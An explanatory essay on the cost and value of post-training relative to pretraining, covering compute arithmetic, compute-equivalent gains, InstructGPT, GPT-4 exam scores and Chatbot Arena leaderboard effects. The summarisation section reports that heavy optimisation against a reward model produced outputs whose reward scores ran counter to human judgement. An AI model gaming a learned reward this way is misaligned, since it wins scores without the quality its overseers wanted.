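# How cheap post-training gains change the economics of frontier AI development

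## The two stages of training and what each costs

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but often handles a plain request badly. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions, writes working code and refuses some requests. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as equipping the model with knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it.

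For years nearly all training compute went into the first stage, pretraining. The research group Epoch AI puts the share at 90–99% when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Yet post-training, which used the small remainder, sometimes improved a model as much as a far larger pretraining run would have. If this holds generally, post-training is a cheap substitute for scale. It may instead be a complement to scale that mainly benefits developers who already have a strong base model and becomes expensive once they all invest in it.

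### Pretraining and its loss

A training item in pretraining is a stretch of text. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.10, its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.10, about 2.3. With a probability of 0.50, the error would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

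The average of these errors is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Researchers usually measure it on text held out from training, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes it as a measure for comparing developers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by his counterpart at Anthropic (Kaplan, 2026), calls it an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

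A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its published losses on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores vary with the tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens) and the data set, which makes it hard to compare different developers' models.

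### Three kinds of post-training

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods, which differ mainly in what a training item looks like.

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a good answer. The prompt might be "Summarise this email in one sentence", and the answer a summary that a person wrote. The model learns to predict the answer token by token, much as in pretraining.

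In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each item of training data consists of a prompt, two answers from the model, and a person's judgement of which answer is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 set the standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning.

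In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each item is a problem whose answer a program can check, such as "What is the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 7?" The model writes several attempts, the program compares each final answer with the correct one, 2, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For a coding problem, the program checks whether the code passes its tests.

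The mix of post-training methods has changed quickly. According to Lambert, developers added more stages to the InstructGPT recipe in 2024, including RLVR. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, and large-scale reinforcement learning became the main part of post-training. In 2026 several developers have been training many models, each specialised in one domain, and merging them into one.

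### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of training cost is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a language model there is a simple rule, which Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes as

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a plain origin. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again, so four more.

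GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, makes a convenient example, because Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published every number. The largest version has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues also state this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, so a single machine of that speed would have needed almost ten years. The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10% for models of this kind. It also counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, which in some designs are a fraction of the total.

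The smaller versions of GPT-3 trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The 1.3-billion-parameter version took about 1/130 of the largest model's compute. Much of the early evidence on post-training uses this proportionality to convert differences in size into differences in compute.

The same rule covers supervised fine-tuning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) applies it to Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters. Orca's fine-tuning used six million examples of roughly 1,000 tokens, each seen four times, which makes 24 billion tokens and about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens had taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning therefore took around 2.5% as much compute as pretraining, which is at the high end of the techniques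 the paper surveyed. Across those techniques, it found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

These percentages cover only computation. One technique in the survey, which trains a checker to judge each step of a mathematical solution, needed about 0.001% of pretraining compute but also 800,000 labels from people. At five seconds a label, that is more than a thousand hours of work.

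### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the text it trains on, whereas supervised training uses text that already exists. The model also has to make many attempts at each problem, because a single attempt gives little to compare.

Suppose a model the size of GPT-3 makes 16 attempts at one mathematics problem, each 5,000 tokens long, for a total of 80,000 tokens. Generating them takes only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, or about 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP. Training on them takes the usual six operations per parameter per token, or another 8.4 × 10^16 FLOP. If the developer discards half the attempts and trains on the rest, the training compute halves but the generation compute stays the same. Because no fixed multiplier fits every run, an outsider who knows a model's size and its number of training problems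 cannot work out the total compute.

Pretraining also provides more feedback per operation. Pretraining on 80,000 tokens gives the model 80,000 predictions to correct, while the 16 attempts give it only 16 scores, each right or wrong. The attempts are still worthwhile because their scores relate directly to whether the model can solve the problem.

Longer tasks make all of this worse. Lambert cites figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, covering a million attempts. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes. The median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes, over 249 turns of acting and reading the result. Long attempts also use a lot of memory on the chips. When no program can check the answer, another language model has to grade it, which takes additional compute. Published totals differ in how much of this they include. Epoch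 AI adds up pretraining and post-training compute without weighting them, and leaves out items such as the generation of synthetic training data.

### Computation outside the training run

Two further ways of improving a model complicate the accounts, because much of their cost falls somewhere other than in the model's own training.

Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while answering. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its reply does about a hundred times the work of one that answers in 200 tokens, and it does so for every question. Davidson and colleagues therefore keep one-time training costs apart from running costs. Some of the techniques they survey need no training at all but make each answer 100 times more expensive. For someone who wants to show once that a model can do a thing, that hardly matters. For a company serving millions of users it may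 decide whether the technique is usable. (Their survey of "post-training enhancements" is wider than post-training proper. It includes prompts, tools and surrounding programs that leave the model's parameters alone.)

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Orca, for example, was trained on six million answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epoch AI describes an older example, DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% understates the total because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to generate the outputs the student learned from. As Davidson and colleagues point out, distillation from a stronger teacher also cannot improve the largest existing models, since they have no better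 model to learn from.

### Scoring the finished model

Pretraining loss describes the base model only. To see what post-training adds, one needs a measure of the finished model, and single benchmarks serve badly because models soon reach the top of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets a capability c, each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and the predicted score is

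score = σ(a × (c − d))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take humans.

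Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their main simplification is to measure capability with a single number, which can't capture everything a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. This limits the index's use for judging post-training, because a technique that greatly improves one skill may barely change it.

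### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare the two stages directly, researchers need a common currency. Davidson and colleagues use training compute. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C. Apply the technique and measure again. Then estimate how much compute, C′, an otherwise similar model would have needed to reach the improved score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio:

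k = C′ / C

So if a technique lifts a model trained with compute C to the score expected at compute kC, the gain is k.

In an invented example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50% on a test of word problems, and every tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. A post-training technique raises the score to 60%. That gain is half of what a tenfold increase would give, so the equivalent compute is k times the original, where k = 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. In general, k = 10^(g/s), where g is the number of points gained and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute would add.

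| Invented test | Points added by tenfold compute (s) | Points added by the technique (g) | Compute-equivalent gain (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 20 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Following instructions | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Recalling facts | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The technique adds ten points on each of the first two tests, but k is about thirty times larger on the second, entirely because extra pretraining improves that score so little. If extra pretraining didn't improve a score at all, k would have no finite value. A very large k can therefore mean that the technique is powerful, or merely that extra pretraining is an inefficient way to improve that particular skill. As the bottom row shows, k depends on both the technique and the task. Extra pretraining tends to improve many skills at once, while many techniques improve only a few.

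Errors in the scaling curve cause errors in k. If the larger comparison model was trained on too little text for its size, it scores lower than its compute should allow, which makes the curve look flatter than it is and k too high. A value measured at one scale also may not hold at another. Davidson and colleagues report gains above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed, but they place little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern.

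The compute used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million or so. Suppose a post-training technique cost 1% of that, or $500,000, and improved performance on a chosen task as much as using five times the training compute would. The resulting model would match a $250 million pretraining run on that task.

### What the gains could change

A laboratory that can buy the same improvement through post-training for a hundredth of the price should move spending there until the price advantage is gone. Laboratories seem to have done something like this, since Lambert reports that post-training now takes most of a frontier laboratory's compute. A stage that has become the largest item in the budget is hard to call cheap, although a technique can stay cheap for someone copying it at small scale while the frontier version grows expensive.

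These costs also affect who can compete. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expected a wide range of actors to be able to extend the capabilities of frontier models, because many could afford fine-tuning even though few could afford pretraining. Three years later, Lambert sees complete, frontier-grade post-training moving out of reach for lack of resources, much as pretraining had by the start of 2023.

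Post-training gains also affect laws that impose extra duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed amount, called a compute threshold. Such a threshold works as long as compute tracks what a model can do. If post-training can multiply the effect of each operation by five or more, a model well below the threshold may perform like one above it, and an unweighted count of FLOP will not reflect the gain.

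## Experiments in which people compared model answers

The idea that post-training can improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in size comes from two experiments on human feedback that OpenAI published in 2020 and 2022. In both, people read several answers to the same prompt and chose the ones they preferred. The models are long obsolete, and human feedback is now one of several parts of post-training, but OpenAI published the model sizes and much of the cost, so we can still check the evidence for the hundredfold figure.

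### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their data set held 123,169 posts, each with its author's own summary. Some models received only supervised fine-tuning on those summaries, while others were fine-tuned and then trained with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 comparisons between summaries.

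Labellers compared models' summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The larger model had also been post-trained, using supervised learning, so the result compares two methods of post-training and provides little evidence about how post-training compares with none.

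Some of the advantage came from length, since the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training. The feedback models' better data may explain some of the rest. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries for the supervised models.

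Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise against the reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. With heavier optimisation, quality fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' judgements. More reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model therefore stops helping at some point, and improving the reward model is expensive. Doubling the number of human comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8.

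### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. The team started from GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote the rest.

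The team began by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers that contractors had written.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine of the models' answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the data set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Ranking yields many comparisons for little of a person's time, though much of the information in comparisons from the same ranking overlaps.

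The team then fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%. (The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a perfect predictor of any one person's choice was never available.)

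The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. To keep the model from drifting into text that fooled the reward model, the team subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its fine-tuned starting point:

reward = r − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining text into this stage for the final version, which it called InstructGPT.

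Contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the labellers who produced it.

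### The cost arithmetic

Ouyang and colleagues published the compute for the largest model, in the same petaflop/s-days as the GPT-3 paper.

| Stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.65% |
| Both post-training stages | 64.9 | 1.78% |

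Post-training thus took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. The published figures leave out the reward model, but including it would hardly change the total. If every prompt had nine answers of 1,000 tokens each, one pass over them with a 6-billion-parameter model would take about 0.1 petaflop/s-days.

These figures are for the 175-billion-parameter model, but the famous comparison used the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Pretraining the small model took roughly 28 petaflop/s-days. Even if its post-training had used as much compute as the large model's, which is surely too high an estimate, the total would be about 93 petaflop/s-days, or a fortieth of what GPT-3 took.

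This sum excludes the contractors' wages and the researchers' time, but Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and compute, including experimental runs, together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Developers have since automated much of the labour. In the modern recipes that Lambert describes, training runs through many rounds of new synthetic answers, which a reward model or another language model scores.

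### What "worth a hundredfold increase in size" means

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". Three features of the experiment show how much the conclusion depends on that qualification.

GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced more story assignments. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of writing exercises, but it is useless to a customer who wants the story. Asked about a piece of code, GPT-3 produced a list of multiple-choice options, although it does answer that question about half the time. The researchers chose both prompts to illustrate the problem. A rater will rightly prefer almost any real attempt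 to replies like these, even from a model that knows much less.

A good prompt narrows the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the customer's request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. With the best text in place, the preference for the large InstructGPT over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%, or from odds of 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that ranking systems use, two hours of prompt-writing closed about half the gap without any training. The small InstructGPT still beat the prompted GPT-3, so the headline result holds even with a good prompt. But the narrower gap suggests that a good deal of what post-training added was already in the base model and could be brought out by a prompt.

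The choice of tasks may also have favored the smaller model. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customers' prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. One illustrative prompt is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which a model with 1.3 billion parameters can answer well. The contractors were also generally told to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which removed some of the cases where a larger model's knowledge would have shown. Fit to the customers' requests mattered a great deal even among fine-tuned models. The team fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two big collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

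The comparison with GPT-3 also understates the benefit of size. All versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while the base model of the smallest InstructGPT had about 230. A large model trained on more text would probably have been harder to beat.

It helps to separate two kinds of improvement. In a preference gain, people choose the model's answers more often. In a capability gain, the model can do something that it previously could not do even with the best prompt. The same training can produce both, but the mathematics of RLHF suggests why the first comes more easily. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes RLHF with an accurate reward model as a "tilt" of the starting model towards more acceptable outputs. With the penalty that OpenAI used, the ideal result of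 training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a good answer scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and β is 0.2. The good answer's weight is then multiplied by e^5, or about 148. If the starting model gave good answers 5% of the time, the tilted model gives them 89% of the time. If it gave them one time in a million, the tilted model still gives them less than one time in 6,000. This kind of training therefore makes a rare good answer common, unless the model almost never found it to begin with. Real training only approximates this formula, but benchmark results show the same pattern.

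### Benchmarks and exams before and after

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning initially lowered GPT-3's scores on public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes with training a model to do what its users want.

The team responded by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning. This reduced the drop in scores on every data set without much weakening the contractors' preference for the model's answers. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. If the method were really equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining, it should have raised these scores substantially, but the team was working to restore them to GPT-3's level.

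Truthfulness improved more clearly. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose answers people had preferred to those of the much larger GPT-3, was slightly less truthful on this test than a GPT-3 of its own size.

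OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a cleaner before-and-after test, giving scores for the GPT-4 base model and the version with RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Both were first given worked examples of similar questions, so the base model could easily recognise that it was supposed to answer.

Although the averages were nearly identical, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is noise, because single exams have few questions. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest with 25 questions, a rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining.

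GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but after RLHF it was much better. Post-training also made its confidence less reliable. The probability the model assigned to an answer generally matched the answer's chance of being right before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards.

The report also shows that a win rate is a poor measure of how much more a model can do. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. Yet on 5,214 prompts from users, labellers preferred GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. InstructGPT had won 85% of comparisons against a GPT-3 with the same pretraining, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the raters and prompts differed.

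The exam result is limited in two ways. OpenAI did not compare the free-response sections, because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured the instruction-following model. The result also applies only to RLHF as it was in early 2023. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which came into wide use later, trains models directly to answer such questions correctly.

### When the preference score becomes the target

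Since 2023 the best-known preference test has been a public website, Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. OpenAI used the same formula to fit its reward model. A high score brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to aim for one.

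*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that the site had let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately shortly before it released Llama 4. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many scores is on average too high, even if every version is equally good.

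To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. On the usual scale, a 17-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 52%, and the gap is well within the margin of error, so choosing the better score is misleading. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked promising in internal tests, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097.

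Their training experiment is more directly relevant to post-training. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, using the same number of steps and changing only how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena. A language model compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the site's users. They also measured each version's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

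| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled with no extra training compute, while MMLU scores did not improve. I hesitate to call the whole gain an illusion, because the models may well have become better at the kinds of tasks the site's visitors ask for. But anyone who treated the win rate as a measure of general capability would have credited the third model with a large advance that a test of knowledge does not detect.

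Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and the site's operators have disputed the findings. Work from 2026 nevertheless points to similar problems. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that dishonest participants could raise nearly every tested model's position in such a ranking without changing the model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for developers entering multiple models. Developers rank their own models, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A developer then gains nothing if a second copy of a model scores higher by luck, although developers may have reasons to misreport their ranking.

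Honest votes can also be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes the familiar problems that longer answers look more helpful and that people sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. People may have no real preference about routine answers.

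*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. This is too strong a claim about preference training in general, since InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3. But the warning is fair for long or specialised tasks, where voters can't easily check the answers. Developers who later trained small models to imitate proprietary ones had the same problem.

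### What buyers pay for

A developer can reply that this matters little commercially, because customers pay for useful answers. A model that could write the story about the frog but returns more assignments instead is worth little to them. On this view, a preference gain is an economic gain even if the model has learned nothing new.

Customers of GPT-3 had to find their own prompts and discard many failed answers. With InstructGPT, they had to do much less of this work. The savings in running costs could be even larger. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needs about 1/134 of the computation of the 175-billion-parameter one for an answer of the same length. If a company's customers are satisfied with the small model, it saves that computation on every answer after it has paid for the training.

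*Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF, credits the method with giving ChatGPT the format and style that let people use it every day. Usability still matters for frontier models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and Lambert noted in *Lecture 12* that their benchmark differences were tiny and did not settle which one to use. The models differed in usability, fit with the product and behaviour over long tasks.

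But the value of a preference gain depends on the buyer and on the competing model. Someone who needs a correct proof or a working program gains little from a more agreeable wrong answer. A regulator worried about the most dangerous thing a model can do learns little from people's preferences on everyday requests. GPT-3 was also an easy opponent because it had received no post-training, so post-training could make up for a rival's smaller size. When both models have received it, size still matters. In the summarisation study, the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

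Competition for votes also affects what developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) treats developers as adapting their investments to how a leaderboard evaluates them, and cites related work in which ranking by win rate can make models more alike. If so, part of what developers spend on preferences buys a leaderboard position that they lose when the next developer spends.

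Customers' standards rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, when most of the votes took place, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so people still agreed about which answer was better even as they rejected both more often.

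Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters were about as dissatisfied at the end of this period as at the start. Across all contests, they rejected both answers 20.6% of the time at the end, compared with 19.4% at the start. A developer therefore has to keep paying for post-training to prevent its customers' opinion of its answers from falling.

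## Studies that convert gains into training compute

Win rates and benchmark scores have no common unit, so in December 2023 Davidson and colleagues converted published results into compute-equivalent gains. They took fourteen techniques from other people's papers and made the conversion where the published scores allowed it, without running experiments of their own.

### How the conversion works

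Ideally, one would compare models from a single family, each with the best balance of size and training data, with and without the technique. Papers rarely report that, so Davidson and colleagues used a more practical procedure:

1. Pick a paper that tests a technique, and a benchmark on which it scores models both with and without it.
2. Look for a smaller model with the technique that beats a larger model without it. The ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain.
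3. If the smaller model falls just short, treat the ratio as a rough estimate. If the paper scores plain models at three or more sizes, fit a curve of score against the logarithm of training compute and read off where it reaches the improved score.
4. If several pairs of models qualify, keep the pair with the highest gain unless there is a specific reason to reject it.

The last rule, taking the highest lower bound, makes sense if the gain is the same at every size, because that bound is then the most informative. If the gain varies with size or the scores are noisy, the rule picks the comparison that makes the gain look largest.

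One case comes from a 2021 OpenAI paper on mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one. A model with about 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems.

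For GPT-3 models, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of sizes. Taking the smaller model's size as 6.7 billion parameters, the gain is at least

175 / 6.7 ≈ 26

The solutions averaged about 200 tokens, so training the verifier took

7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens

or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. (Writing the solutions in the first place would add about a third to that.) Each answer now requires 100 solutions and 100 ratings, so it costs about 200 times as much as before.

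Other cases depend on a fitted curve. In a later OpenAI paper, people checked every step of the training solutions instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 points. The paper also reports that a model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pretraining compute. The line is fitted to only two points, so there is no way to check that the relationship is linear.

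### Results across five families of techniques

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five families. These are some of their estimates:

| Family | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer: learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
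| Tool use | RETRO: looking up similar text while writing | Up to 43, almost none on some data sets | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | From 2 to over 26 | None | 5–50× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: reasoning step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS: a program that makes the model search through many attempts | Over 10 on coding | None | 80× |
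| Solution selection | Verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Solution selection | AlphaCode's training and selection methods | About 6 on coding | 0.45% | Under 2× |
| Data generation | Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on the model's own coding puzzles, after a program has checked the solutions | Over 22 on coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |

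Several of the gains are above 20 times, and Davidson and colleagues give 5 to 30 times as the typical range on relevant benchmarks. But the gain from a single technique can vary more between tests than gains vary between techniques. InstructGPT is the extreme case, with an estimated gain of over 3,900 times at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks.

Only the techniques that need extra compute just once involve training, so the gains from solved examples, chain-of-thought prompts and scaffolding are not evidence about fine-tuning. The verifier is an in-between case because fine-tuning produces a second model that grades the answers, while the model that writes them is unchanged. The best evidence on post-training proper comes from Toolformer, Minerva and the coding puzzles, where fine-tuning improved the model and each answer took no more compute than before.

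The boundary between prompting and training has moved, however. Chain of thought began as a way of wording a prompt. By 2022 researchers were fine-tuning models on chains of reasoning the models had generated themselves, and the reasoning models of 2024 and later learn to produce them through reinforcement learning.

### Training costs and running costs

The verifier case shows how inference compute can cancel a saving in pretraining. The small model, with 100 solutions and 100 ratings per problem, uses about eight times as much compute as a single answer from the large model. Choosing the small model saves roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining, but with solutions of 200 tokens, the extra inference compute uses up that saving after about 650 million answers. A research group would never generate that many answers, but a chatbot with a billion weekly users would within a week if each user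 asked one question.

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is a more extreme example of this trade. Its 300-million-parameter model with a million attempts at each problem beat the 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand attempts. The gain is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold, but making a thousand times as many attempts with a model one thirtieth the size takes about 30 times as much computation per problem. Techniques like this shift computation from training to use, which a high compute-equivalent gain doesn't reflect.

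Davidson and colleagues' estimates of post-training compute are also rough. For InstructGPT, they put it at 0.31% of pretraining compute, while OpenAI's own figures for the largest model come to 1.78%. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, where Davidson and colleagues counted the tokens in the model's answers once and assumed that each took as much compute as a pretraining token. The total is still small, but the error is a reason to treat their lowest percentages with some caution.

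### Whether gains multiply

If learning to use tools is worth a factor of 20 and a verifier is worth 26, the two together are worth a factor of 520 only if their gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several techniques address the same task, but they found few studies that reported results for techniques both separately and together.

The AlphaCode study is one of the few that convert gains into training compute. Its developers added six improvements, one after another, to a 1-billion-parameter model. The model solved 6.7% of problems at the start, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% after each successive addition. Half of the additions slightly lowered the score, although some of that may be noise. Together, the six were equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute.

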